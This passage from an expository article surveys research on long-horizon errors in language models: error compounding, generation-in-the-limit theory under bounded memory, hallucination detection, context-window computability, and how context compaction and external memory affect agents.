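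The perfect count was also easy to disrupt. Serval added 10 to one past count, and the model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs, much like the learner in Kääriäinen's copying example. When a reminder of the true count came before each later record, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. A block of irrelevant text before each record made the count fail in every run. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from a related hypothesis, that even a model's own earlier output can make it less reliable if that output is irrelevant to the current problem.

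In another preprint, *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on a task in which one wrong digit ruins the result. The task was to compute an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 calls to software tools. The tools did the arithmetic exactly, and the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next.

On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct, or 62%. Pai and Xian compare this with the 14% they would expect from 99% reliability per step, and conclude that the difficulty of long tasks isn't fundamental. But a constant reliability of 99.75% per step would give 62%, so the result is consistent with errors compounding. Another 71 runs on those servers never produced an answer. Some were abandoned development runs, but if all 71 counted as failures, the success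 rate would be 20%.

The errors were clearly not independent, though, because seven failed runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the hash's 64 rounds. Success also collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, whereas removing old reasoning may have helped in the running-sum task. Depending on the task, old text can therefore contain information the model needs or lead to errors.

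Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D worlds with several stages that have to work together in sequence. On one task, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and of Claude Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's Claude Code software fell to about a fifth of their short-task level at 13 stages. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in OpenAI's Codex software. This benchmark can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, since connecting 13 stages is harder than connecting two.

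### Recovering from a mistake

The formula (1 − e)ⁿ also assumes that models never recover, and the evidence on recovery is mixed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that asking models to correct their reasoning without outside feedback doesn't reliably help and can make answers worse. In one comparison of three models, GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and then fixed 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly and fixed 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to find. If neither model had changed any right answers to wrong ones, the stronger model would still have finished ahead, with about 95% correct against 75%.

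Recovery is especially hard when the mistake leaves no visible contradiction. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a missing filter in an early database query can affect every later step of an AI agent's work, since each step reuses the result as if it were correct. *LEAD* (2026) argues that larger models make fewer errors per step but that errors still compound, and that long tasks need to be broken into parts to stay stable. Serval's reminders worked because they supplied the true count from outside, and a model checking its own work doesn't have that count.

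### The assumption that decides the question

Even without recovery, the probability of a correct text can stay above a fixed level at every length if the risks at successive tokens add up to a small enough total. They do under Foster and colleagues' assumption that the class contains the true distribution, provided that longer texts don't require a more complex model and the number of training texts stays the same. In the example with D at most 0.0071, the risks over 100,000 tokens add up to about 0.7%, an average of 7 in 100 million per token. LeCun's argument depends on a minimum risk at every token, but in this example even a minimum of one in 10,000 is impossible.

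Real models don't satisfy the assumption exactly, but a misspecified model's error doesn't have to grow with length. Model A was also misspecified, yet it was as reliable over 10,000 tokens as over 1,000 because its failures were confined to a few texts. Model B's errors grew because its small flaw affected every token. Whether error must grow with length therefore depends on whether the model's flaw recurs at every step. In the models that Sinha and colleagues tested, it evidently did when they kept running totals without reasoning. Those models could also have learned sums perfectly and still done badly on this task, because the theorem only covers texts like those in the training data, and few published texts contain a hundred turns of running totals.

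## What a learner with bounded memory can still guarantee

The bounds in the last section depend on how often different texts occur. Another branch of theory, called generation in the limit, doesn't use probabilities. Researchers in this area study whether a program that learns only from valid examples can reach a point after which it never produces anything invalid. With unlimited memory, it can do so under very general conditions. In 2026, two groups of researchers worked out how much of this guarantee still holds when the program can store only a little of its input.

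### Identifying a language and generating from it

On an endless street, every even house number exists. On the odd side, the houses either stop at some number or go on forever. A learner receives existing house numbers one at a time, in any order, and every existing number eventually turns up. Nobody tells the learner that a number doesn't exist.

In this theory, a language is an infinite set of valid strings, so each possible street is a language. The learner knows the collection of possible streets, but not which one is the target, the street its examples come from. To identify the target, it must name a language after every example and, from some point on, always name the right one. To generate from the target, it must, from some point on, output only valid numbers that haven't appeared yet. It doesn't have to know when it has reached that point.

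Identification is impossible here. An adversary who chooses the order of the examples presents 1 and then even numbers until the learner guesses that the odd side stops at 1. The adversary then presents 3 and more even numbers until the learner guesses that the odd side stops at 3, and so on. Every house number eventually appears, so the odd side never stops, but the learner guesses infinitely often that it does. Generation is trivial, because the learner can output a new even number every time.

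In 1967, E. Mark Gold introduced identification in the limit and showed that a learner can identify the target in any finite collection of languages but not in some infinite ones. In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections allow identification, and few infinite ones do. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the preprint *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026) explain that the algorithm lists the languages that contain all the examples so far and picks out a chain in which each language lies inside the one before. Far enough down the chain, the algorithm reaches a language that lies inside the target.

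*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) connects this with hallucination by treating each language as a possible world and each string as a statement, so that an invalid string is a false statement. The positive result is consistent with Xu and colleagues' theorem that every model gets some question wrong. That theorem assumes that the model must answer every question, but the learner on the street never has to say whether number 4,001 exists.

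### Avoiding errors by leaving things out

If a street has infinitely many houses on both its odd and even sides, a learner that outputs only even numbers misses half of the house numbers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can miss more, because the language it settles on may cover a vanishing share of the target language.

According to *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026), Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas proved that a collection must meet a slightly weaker version of Angluin's condition for a learner to avoid errors while missing only finitely many valid strings. The street doesn't meet this condition, as the same adversary shows. If the odd side stopped at 1, the learner would eventually have to leave out all higher odd numbers. Once it does, the adversary presents 3 and waits for the learner to leave out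 everything above 3. The adversary repeats this with each odd number in turn, so the odd side is endless, but the learner leaves out almost all of it infinitely many times.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem involves a similar choice between avoiding errors and covering all real text. A program that repeated only the 800 known birthdays was never wrong, but it left out a fifth of real text because data was missing. In the street example, the learner receives every valid number and still can't both avoid invalid numbers and produce all the valid ones, because valid examples never rule out a language that is too large.

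A learner that only has to cover a fixed share of the target does better. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites an algorithm by Kleinberg and Fan Wei that eventually stops making errors on any countable collection while its outputs cover half the target. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the learner is not allowed to repeat the examples, and the adversary can present half the strings before the learner outputs them.

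### A learner that remembers nothing

These algorithms use every example they have received. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider a learner with no memory, whose output depends only on the latest example. It doesn't keep a count of earlier examples.

The learner now outputs an infinite set of strings at each step, and from some point on, every string in the set must be valid. If it output a single string instead, a memoryless learner couldn't tell whether that string was new. Dropping the requirement that the string be new would make the task trivial, because the learner could repeat the example it had just received. An infinite set always contains a new string, although reliably picking one out would require a record of past examples.

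The basic rule is to output the strings that belong to every language containing the latest example. After seeing house number 7, the learner outputs the even numbers and 1, 3, 5 and 7, which exist on every street that has a number 7.

This rule fails when the languages share only finitely many strings. Suppose one language consists of the even numbers and the other of 2 and the odd numbers. When the learner sees 2, any infinite set it outputs is wrong for at least one of them. The adversary can choose that language as the target and present 2 at every second step, so the learner repeats its mistake forever. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore assume that each example appears only finitely many times. Under this assumption, they prove that a memoryless learner can generate from every countable collection.

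For an infinite collection, the learner applies the rule to only part of the list. After string number x, it takes the first n languages, keeps those that contain the string, and outputs the strings they share. It uses the largest n, up to x, that makes this output infinite. Suppose the target is language 10. The output can contain an error only if n is below 10, which happens only for the first nine strings and for strings in a finite overlap of some of the first ten languages. There are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such overlaps, so only finitely many examples cause an error. Once those examples stop appearing, every output is valid.

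A learner therefore doesn't need to remember its examples to stop making errors. It needs them to cover more of the language.

### The cost in coverage

With infinitely many possible languages, a learner with no memory can't guarantee any positive share of the target. For a collection of k languages, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the best share it can guarantee is

1/μ(k − 1),

where μ(z) is the central binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose half of z things (rounding down if z is odd). For five languages, μ(4) = 6, so the share is one sixth. The table shows a collection that forces the learner down to this share. Each language contains the positive whole numbers that leave certain remainders when divided by 6.

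| Language | Remainders |
|---|---|
| All | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 4, 5 |
| C | 0, 2, 4 |
| D | 0, 3, 5 |

Suppose the target is All and the latest example is 7, which has remainder 1. The learner can't rule out A or B as the target. Apart from finitely many mistakes, it must therefore output only numbers that belong to all three, which are the numbers with remainder 1. The same argument applies to the other remainders, so the output never covers more than a sixth of the target for long.

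No collection of five languages is worse than this. To prove it, Kleinberg and colleagues label each string in the target with the other languages that contain it. There are 16 possible labels, and they fit into six chains in which each label includes the one before, such as none, A, AB, ABC and ABCD. Together the chains cover the whole target, so at least one of them covers a sixth or more. Whenever an example has the first label in that chain, the basic rule outputs every string in the chain. (If only finitely many strings have that label, the next one takes its place.)

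The learner is guaranteed to reach this share infinitely often, but not necessarily every time. The measure, upper density, is also generous, because it counts along the target's strings in order and takes the highest share that the output keeps returning to. If it took the lowest such share instead, no positive share could be guaranteed for three or more languages. Two languages could split the target into alternating blocks, each far longer than everything before it, so that each language's share keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1.

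The upper-density guarantee also shrinks quickly as the collection grows. With 21 languages, it is one in 184,756.

### Recent examples and chosen examples

Kleinberg and colleagues then give the learner some memory of past examples, either the most recent ones, in a sliding window, or a few that the learner chooses to keep. For five languages, the guaranteed shares are as follows.

| Past examples in memory | Guaranteed share |
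|---|---|
| None | 1/6 |
| A sliding window of any fixed length | 1/6 |
| One chosen example | 1/3 |
| Two chosen examples | 1/2 |
| Three chosen examples | 1 |

A learner with both 7 and 9 in its window could output all of A, which is half the target, because only A and All contain both numbers. The adversary can prevent this with filler. Suppose A, B, C and D also contain all the powers of 2, which are too sparse to change any of the shares. An example such as 64 then doesn't rule out any language. The adversary presents 7, then some powers of 2, then 9, then more powers of 2, and keeps going with longer and longer runs of filler. Eventually every run is longer than the window, so the window never holds more than one informative number, much as filler pushed the hero's name out of the context window in the earlier story. The same sequence defeats a window of any fixed size.

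Filler doesn't affect a learner that chooses what to keep, because the learner stores an example only if it rules out at least one language that was still possible. After b stored examples, at most k − b languages are left, so the guarantee becomes 1/μ(k − b − 1). For five languages and one stored example, this is 1/μ(3) = 1/3.

With three stored examples, at most two languages remain possible, the target and one other. If infinitely many of the target's strings lie outside the other language, the learner outputs the whole target each time it sees one of those strings. Otherwise, the two languages share all but finitely many of the target's strings, so outputting their overlap is enough to achieve a share of 1.

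Kleinberg and colleagues don't prove that these guarantees are the best possible for chosen examples. In the collection above, the learner does better than one third with a single stored example. After it stores 7, only All, A and B are left. 12 is in neither A nor B, so when it arrives, the learner outputs All. But in general, the number of stored examples has to grow with the number of languages for this guarantee to stay useful. With 21 languages, the formula requires 18 stored examples to guarantee half the target.

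### Remembering a guess

Another learner in the paper remembers no examples, only its last guess. With five languages, the guess takes three bits to store. The learner starts at the top of the list A, B, C, D, All, keeps its guess while each new example fits, and otherwise moves down one place. If the target is C, it moves past A and B and then stays at C, because no example contradicts it. If the target is All, examples outside the other four languages eventually move it to All. The list has to put smaller languages before larger ones that contain them, since valid examples never contradict a guess that is too large.

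For every finite collection of languages, a learner of this kind settles on one that differs from the target in at most finitely many strings. The share of the target it covers is therefore 1. No sliding window can guarantee this once the collection has three or more languages, because a window holds only the latest examples, whereas the learner's guess reflects all the examples that led to it. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the type of memory can matter more than the amount.

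However, the finitely many differences can include permanent errors. Suppose the three possible languages are the multiples of 3 together with 1, with 2, or with both. To identify the target exactly, the learner must distinguish four situations, in which it has received neither 1 nor 2, only 1, only 2, or both. Its memory has only three possible contents, one for each guess, so it fails for some target and some order of examples. For instance, it could settle on the language with both numbers when 2 is invalid, and no later example would correct it.

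### Memory measured in bits

Flammarion and colleagues measure memory in bits instead of examples. Their peer-reviewed paper covers languages that a finite automaton can recognise. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of s states. With no limit on s, near-complete coverage is impossible even with unlimited memory, so they assume the learner knows a limit on s.

There are at most 2¹⁰⁰ × 100²⁰⁰ automata with 100 states and a two-letter alphabet, so the learner can store its current guess in about 1,430 bits. It moves through an ordered list of automata much as the last-guess learner does, using some extra working memory to find the next one. The total memory grows only polynomially with the number of states and letters.

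The learner settles on an automaton that disagrees with the target on finitely many strings. By a theorem about automata, those strings have at most 2s − 2 letters, or 198 in this case. The learner outputs only longer strings, so all its outputs are valid.

The learner omits a finite but enormous number of strings, since it leaves out every valid one among the roughly 8 × 10⁵⁹ strings of up to 198 letters. If it instead included all the short strings, it would cover the whole target but could make a similar number of errors. For an automaton with a million states, the guarantee would begin at strings of about two million symbols, longer than most books.

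A learner with much more memory could also store all the short examples and identify the target exactly. The number of bits this takes grows exponentially with s, and Flammarion and colleagues prove that any learner that omits far fewer than 2ˢ strings also needs memory that grows exponentially with s. With 100 states and a million bits of memory, every learner omits more than 10¹⁵ strings for some target.

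The proof treats the learner's memory as a message. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a long text in a two-letter alphabet. Each position in the text has two blocks of strings, one for each letter. For each position, Alice presents the learner with the block for the letter that is not in her text. She then sends Bob the contents of the learner's memory. Bob picks a position, loads the memory into his own copy of the learner, and presents both blocks for all the other positions. The only block still missing is the one that matches Alice's letter at the position Bob picked. If the learner omits fewer strings than a block contains, it must eventually output something from every block it has received, and it cannot output anything from the missing one, so Bob can infer the letter from the learner's output. Bob could have picked any position, so the memory must contain the whole text.

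The two results leave open whether a learner with a small memory could reduce its omissions from about 2²ˢ to about 2ˢ.

### Training examples and prompts

The sliding window in these theorems holds examples the learner is still using to work out the language, so it differs from a context window, which holds the text that an already trained model is continuing. The theorem about sliding windows therefore doesn't imply that a longer context window is useless. Training is closer to the learner that remembers its last guess, because each update starts from the current parameters, uses a new batch of text, and keeps only the new parameters.

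The theory also doesn't include prompts, as Karbasi and colleagues point out about their own version. A learner that chooses its own subject can keep to even house numbers, but a chatbot has to respond to what its users ask. The theory also defines a string as valid if it belongs to the language, so a theorem about single statements doesn't cover contradictions between them unless each string stands for a whole text.

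Kleinberg and colleagues' theorems limit only the learner's memory of examples. The learner has unrestricted access to the complete collection of languages and can tell whether any group of them has infinitely many strings in common, which no program can do in general. Kleinberg and colleagues leave open how much of their result would still hold if this access were limited. The theorems also don't bound the number of errors the learner makes before it stops making them.

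### Allowing errors to continue

In a preprint that puts no limit on memory, Panigrahi and colleagues let the learner keep making errors indefinitely, as long as errors make up at most a fraction β of its outputs in the long run. This allowance affects whether generation is possible only for uncountable collections of languages, because a learner can already generate from any countable collection with finitely many errors.

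One such collection is built on an infinite tree in which every node has two children and a node at depth d holds d strings. Each language consists of all the strings along one infinite path from the root. When an example comes from a node, all the other strings at that node are valid too, so the learner can output one that hasn't appeared. It runs out of safe outputs only when the examples have used up the node, because it can't tell which child comes next. The adversary then continues with a child that makes the learner's output wrong.

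This happens at most once per node, and the nodes keep getting larger, so the error rate falls to zero even though the errors never stop. In 5,050 steps, the adversary can use up at most 100 nodes, so at most 2% of the outputs are wrong. In 500,500 steps, it can use up at most 1,000 nodes, so at most 0.2% are wrong.

For every β above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues also construct a collection on which a learner can achieve an error rate of β but no lower. The extreme case is the collection of all infinite sets of whole numbers, where the adversary can prevent the learner from ever being right by always continuing with a number larger than every example and output so far. Tolerating errors doesn't necessarily improve coverage. On one collection, a learner can eventually avoid errors completely, but the share it can guarantee to cover is zero however many errors it is allowed.

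These results give little reason to think real models must make errors at some fixed rate. Programs can be numbered, so the languages they can check form a countable collection, and a learner can in principle stop making errors on those languages.

### Detecting hallucinations

If a model can't avoid errors by itself, a second program might detect them. In Karbasi and colleagues' peer-reviewed paper, the detector receives valid examples and can check whether the model would output any given string. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model ever outputs anything invalid.

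Detecting hallucinations is provably possible for exactly the collections that allow identification, so it is impossible on the endless street. Suppose the model outputs every whole number. If the odd side stops at 1, the detector must eventually report a hallucination. When it does, the adversary presents 3, waits for the next report, then presents 5, and so on. The odd side is then endless and the model makes no errors, but the detector reports hallucinations infinitely often.

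The general proof uses the detector to identify the target language, treating each candidate as if it were a model's output. The examples eventually rule out any candidate that lacks a valid string, the detector rules out any that contains an invalid one, and neither rules out the target.

Detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector also receives invalid strings labelled as such. It reports a hallucination as soon as it finds one of these strings among the model's outputs. The test in the paper's proof would also flag a model for leaving out a valid string, but this is easy to correct. Karbasi and colleagues see the detection result as support for training on human feedback, which includes judgments that a response is wrong.

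The theorem requires every invalid string to appear eventually with its label, and it doesn't show how many labels a useful detector would need. It also concerns whether a model hallucinates at all, while most users want to know whether a particular statement is false. A labelled false string can prove that a model hallucinates, but if no such string has appeared so far, one may still appear later.

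## Whether notes, summaries and tools lift the limit of the window

When a text outgrows the context window, the software around the model can summarise the older part, save notes to a file or search a collection of documents, and then put what the model needs back into the window. Windows have also grown. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists models with windows of 200,000 to about a million tokens, and estimates the length of *War and Peace* at about 753,000. A window that size would hold the whole 10,000-token story, including the hero's name.

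### The window as working memory

Suppose a model can write as much scratch work as it likes but can use only the last s tokens of it. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, worked out exactly which problems such a model can solve. For inputs of n tokens and a window of s(n) tokens, where s(n) is at least n, their theorem is

WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)].

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that a transformer of fixed size can solve with a window of order s(n). The right side is the set that an ordinary program can solve with memory of order s(n). ("Of order" means up to a constant factor.)

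In one half of the proof, a program imitates the model. The program stores the last s(n) tokens, computes the next one, adds it to the store and deletes the oldest. It then reuses its working space for the following token. However much the model writes, the program only needs enough memory for the stored tokens and the working space, so the model can't solve any problem that requires more memory than that.

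The other half has a model imitate a program, using an idea that Emil Post published in 1936. A full window works like a queue, because each new token pushes out the oldest one. Just before a token leaves, the model can write it again at the other end of the queue, unchanged or altered.

For example, suppose the window holds # 1 1 0 1, where # marks the start and the digits are the number eleven in binary, smallest digit first. To add one, the model rewrites the five symbols in order. It copies the #, turns the first two 1s into 0s, carrying each time, turns the 0 into 1, and copies the last digit. The window now holds # 0 0 1 1, which is twelve. Each new token depends only on the oldest token in the window, which holds the symbol to rewrite, and the newest, which also records whether there is a carry. Li and Wang show that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can look up these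 two tokens and apply the rule.

By repeating this, a model with a window of 301 tokens could count to 2³⁰⁰. With room for a formula as well, it could solve the satisfiability problem for 300 variables by testing all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of values, but its scratch work would be far too long to produce in practice. The theorem bounds the memory a problem needs but puts no useful limit on the length of the output. In the general construction, a program that takes t steps and uses s cells of memory needs on the order of t × s tokens, because going back one cell can mean rewriting the whole queue. A million steps in a memory of 1,000 cells would take about a billion tokens.

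For longer inputs, Li and Wang change only the positional encoding, the part of the model that represents how far back each token is. They prove that suitable parameters exist, not that training on text would find them. The proof also requires the model to always take the most probable token and to copy every symbol in the window without error on each pass. If the 301-token counter miscopied one symbol in a million, it would make a mistake about every 3,300 passes and continue from the wrong number.

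The theorem also requires the whole input to fit in the window, so it doesn't apply when the text is too long.

### One fixed model or a family of models

A system is Turing-complete if it can run any program on inputs of any length. In *Position*, a peer-reviewed position paper at ICML, Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue that Li and Wang's theorem and many like it don't establish this for any real model. In these theorems, the window or the numerical precision grows with the input, so longer inputs require a different model. Cui and colleagues compare this to electronic circuits, which engineers can design to multiply numbers of any given length, although no single circuit multiplies numbers of every length. In their view, such theorems show what resources a task needs, which is still worth knowing.

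A deployed model has a fixed window and fixed precision. To handle text longer than the window, it needs software that decides which tokens go into the window at each step. Cui and colleagues call this software a context manager and show that what the whole system can compute depends heavily on it.

| How the software handles text that doesn't fit | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| It replaces the text in the window with a summary, then reads on | At most what a program with a fixed amount of memory can |
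| It keeps all the text in a queue, shows the model the front, removes the first token and adds the new one at the back | What a program can with memory in proportion to the input |
| It uses the same queue but can add two tokens at each step | Anything that any program can |
| It lets the model read and write an external memory | Anything that any program can |

The limit in the first row follows from counting. Once the software has replaced the old text, the window holds everything that remains of it, and there are only finitely many possible windows. Suppose the system has to check whether the second half of a text repeats the first. If the first half is long enough, there are more possible first halves than possible windows, so two different first halves must leave the same window. If the same second half then follows each, the system gives the same answer both times, even when the second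 half repeats only one of them.

The queue in the second row avoids this because nothing is lost, whereas an ordinary sliding window discards old tokens for good. The queue works like the binary counter, except that most of it is outside the window, and a window of two tokens is enough. The last two rows come from earlier work by Schuurmans and others. For external memory, they tested a real model on each kind of step but didn't construct a transformer that provably performs those steps.

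These distinctions matter less in practice than they appear to in the table. A model with a million-token window can compare two texts of 400,000 tokens each without any summary, so the first limit applies only to longer inputs. Turing-completeness is also easy to achieve. Cui and colleagues point out that a system whose software can run Python programs is Turing-complete whatever model it contains. For hallucination, it is more useful to know which facts remain after the software shortens the text.

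### A summary written before the question

Compaction is the shortening of a long text so that generation can continue. It is common in agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly and carry out the actions it requests, such as editing a file. When the record of an agent's work nears the limit of the window, the software usually prompts the model to summarize the record, then continues from the summary.

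The model writes the summary before it receives the question that the summary will be used to answer. Suppose the old text records n coin tosses, and a later question will ask for the result of one of them. If the model received the question first, it would need to keep only one bit. Since the question comes later, it must keep all n. There are 2ⁿ possible records, and any two differ in at least one toss. If two records had the same summary, the model would give the same answer about that toss for both and be wrong about one of them. To always answer correctly, it therefore needs 2ⁿ different summaries, which takes n bits.

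Allowing some errors helps only a little. If the model may be wrong about each toss with probability ε, the summary needs at least

n × [1 − H(ε)] bits, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

H(ε) is the uncertainty that remains about a toss after the model has answered. Because the tosses are independent, the information needed for each one adds up, as in Zhou's limit on fixed-size states. For 1,000 tosses, an error rate of 1% requires 919 bits and an error rate of 10% requires 531. With a 100-bit summary, the model gets at least 32% of questions wrong. If it kept 100 of the tosses and guessed the rest, it would get about 45% wrong.

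In the preprint *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this by treating compaction as a communication problem. Alice, who stands for the step that writes the summary, has the full record and sends Bob a single message. Bob, who stands for the later call to the model, then receives a question and has to answer it from the message alone. Any method for one problem also works for the other, with the same errors, so the shortest summary that achieves a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that achieves it. This is true whether the error rate is averaged over likely questions or measured on the worst question, provided that whoever chooses the question hasn't seen the summary.

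Known results about messages therefore apply to summaries:

- Suppose there are 1,024 possible items, each of which takes 10 bits to name, and the question is which of them were in the text. A free-form summary can use one bit per possible item, or 1,024 bits in all. Software that can only keep or delete items needs 10,240 bits in the worst case.
- To recognise N recorded items while wrongly accepting a share ε of others, a summary needs about N log₂(1/ε) bits, the same formula that Guo and Li found for a model's parameters.
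- Suppose an agent has recorded which software packages a project uses, and a user then asks whether any of them is on a list of packages with security flaws. The list could consist of any single package, so the summary must give the right answer for every package that exists. That takes about as much space as the original record.

Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They gave it 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, and told it that the summary would be used only to check whether a given address was on the list. They then asked 200 such questions, half of them about addresses on the list. In three runs, the model was wrong 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the time, no better than guessing. With the whole list in its window, it was wrong 2% of the time.

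The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, or roughly 1,800 characters. They described the kinds of address on the list, such as phishing pages and hockey sites, with a note that the list itself couldn't be preserved. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this task, would have been wrong about a third of the time at the same size. With about 144,000 bits, a fiftieth of the list's size, its false acceptance rate would have been 1%. The service therefore did much worse than information theory requires. But this was one service and one unusual task, and the theorem doesn't show that a language model could build or read such a filter.

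Unlike coin tosses, most conversations contain much that is predictable or will never matter again, so a short summary can be good enough if the model can guess what it will need. The model could avoid guessing by rereading the full record after each question, but this is expensive and slow. For a record of 800,000 tokens, Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that writing a new 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes.

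### Files, search and checking programs

The bounds on summaries assume that the old text is gone when the question arrives, which is false if the software has saved it to a file. Suppose a file holds a million coin tosses. Once the question is in the window, the model only has to output the position of one toss, which takes 20 bits, and the software returns the result. In the communication problem, this is equivalent to letting Bob ask Alice a question. A search engine gives the model the same kind of access to facts that were never in the window or the training data.

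A checking program removes the assumption in LeCun's formula that an answer never recovers from an error, because it can reject a bad passage and have the model write another. If the program compares every mention of the hero's name with a saved copy and rejects any that differ, the correct name persists indefinitely, as it did with truncated sampling. *ConWriter* (2026) describes a system for writing long stories that combines a memory with validation and repair in this way.

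A checker can only test what someone has written down in a form it can use. It can easily compare names or multiply two factors, but a gradual change in a character's motives is much harder to catch. If a saved fact is wrong, the checker will enforce the mistake. For example, if the saved birthday for Adam Kalai were wrong, the model would give the same wrong date every time.

So with external memory, the model is limited by how well the system works rather than by capacity. The fact has to be in the file, and the model has to retrieve it and then use it.

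### What gets written down

In the preprint *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often compaction causes an agent to fail. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs and stopped the agent partway through each one. One of twelve models then cut the record of the agent's work to about 10% of its length, and the agent continued from the shortened record. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

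The agent could take only as many further actions as it had taken in the original run, so this tight limit, rather than missing information, may have caused some of the failures. The differences between kinds of task are more informative. The table shows the agent's accuracy when compaction came early, midway or late.

| Share of the task already done | Web search | Coding | Coding with no summary at all |
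|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

In coding tasks, the agent's progress was saved in the project's files, so it could often finish the work even with no record of what it had done. When the researchers also reset the files to their original state, its accuracy at the latest compaction point fell from 71.9% to 15.6%. In web search, the evidence the agent had found existed only in the record, so a later compaction could lose more of it.

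When a summary in CompAct-Bench left out something important, the agent more often repeated work it had already done. *T1* (2026) reports the same problem during another agent's training, where a mismatched setting made 98.3% of full summaries fail and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. When a summary in CompAct-Bench distorted information, for example by presenting a tentative finding as settled, the agent more often committed to something it hadn't verified. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, in which a model treats its own guess as evidence.

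Instructions are especially easy to lose. In the preprint *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The request for a summary explicitly asked the model to keep constraints, but the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the thirtieth left out 2.65. Each summary was based on the one before, so lost rules did not come back. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary on average, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

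Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary dropped 19% of them. It lost only 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer from its own files what it is building, but not that a user told it to leave something alone.

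### What gets retrieved

Salle and colleagues wrote the full record to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it, but task scores didn't improve. On a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. One likely reason saving the record didn't help is that the agents could already recover most of what they needed from their project files. Also, when compaction drops a rule, nothing in the context shows that it's missing, so the agent has no reason to look for it.

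When a model can easily find the information it needs again, a short context seems to hurt its performance little. Compacting at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no clear difference to the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have million-token windows. Belcak and colleagues report little or no loss of accuracy across a broad range of long tasks when frequent compaction keeps the context short, typically within about 16,000 to 50,000 tokens. They question whether long windows are needed at all, since generating a token at 256,000 tokens of context costs 3.6 to 7 times as much as at 16,000.

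Differences between the tests may explain why this seems to conflict with the heavy losses in CompAct-Bench. Belcak and colleagues put long inputs in files that the model could read selectively, while the searching agent in CompAct-Bench had to find lost evidence again without any extra actions. Salle and colleagues' results also suggest caution, because a benchmark score can stay the same while the agent loses the user's instructions.

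### Whether the model uses what is in the window

Models can also miss information that is in the window, though recent models rarely miss a single stated fact. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports recall of 98% to 100% for five models on texts of up to 64,000 tokens. At greater lengths, recall began to depend on the format of the text. For Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the best and worst formats was 11.7 percentage points at 256,000 tokens and 20 points at 512,000. For Gemini Flash, the gap was 5 and 6.7 points at the same lengths.

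The position of the relevant text can matter much more, depending on the model. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed school mathematics problems at the end or in the middle of filler text that included worked solutions. At 8,000 tokens, a Qwen model solved 90% of the problems at the end but only 4% of those in the middle. A MiMo model scored 12 points lower in the middle than at the end at 8,000 tokens, and 88 points lower at 64,000. A DeepSeek model showed no drop at any length tested. Since every problem was inside the window, the window's size didn't cause these failures, and the DeepSeek result shows that they aren't inevitable.

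Models do worse when the answer isn't stated anywhere and they have to work it out from the whole text. In the preprint *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. In one task, cups with balls under them change places repeatedly, and the model has to say where the balls end up. The leading models were close to perfect at recall even at 512,000 tokens, but on this task and two similar ones they often did no better than simple guessing strategies. Some models' scores on the benchmark's tasks fell by up to 80% as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

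Li and Wang's theorem implies that a model needs very little memory to follow the cups, since it could write out the new positions after every swap. A short program could also track them. But Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code. They gave the reasoning models they ran at lengths up to 128,000 tokens about 16,000 extra tokens for scratch work, too few to write out every step of a very long input, and many of those models ran out before they finished. So the test shows how badly models track a changing situation without enough room to write, but it doesn't show that they would fail with notes or tools.

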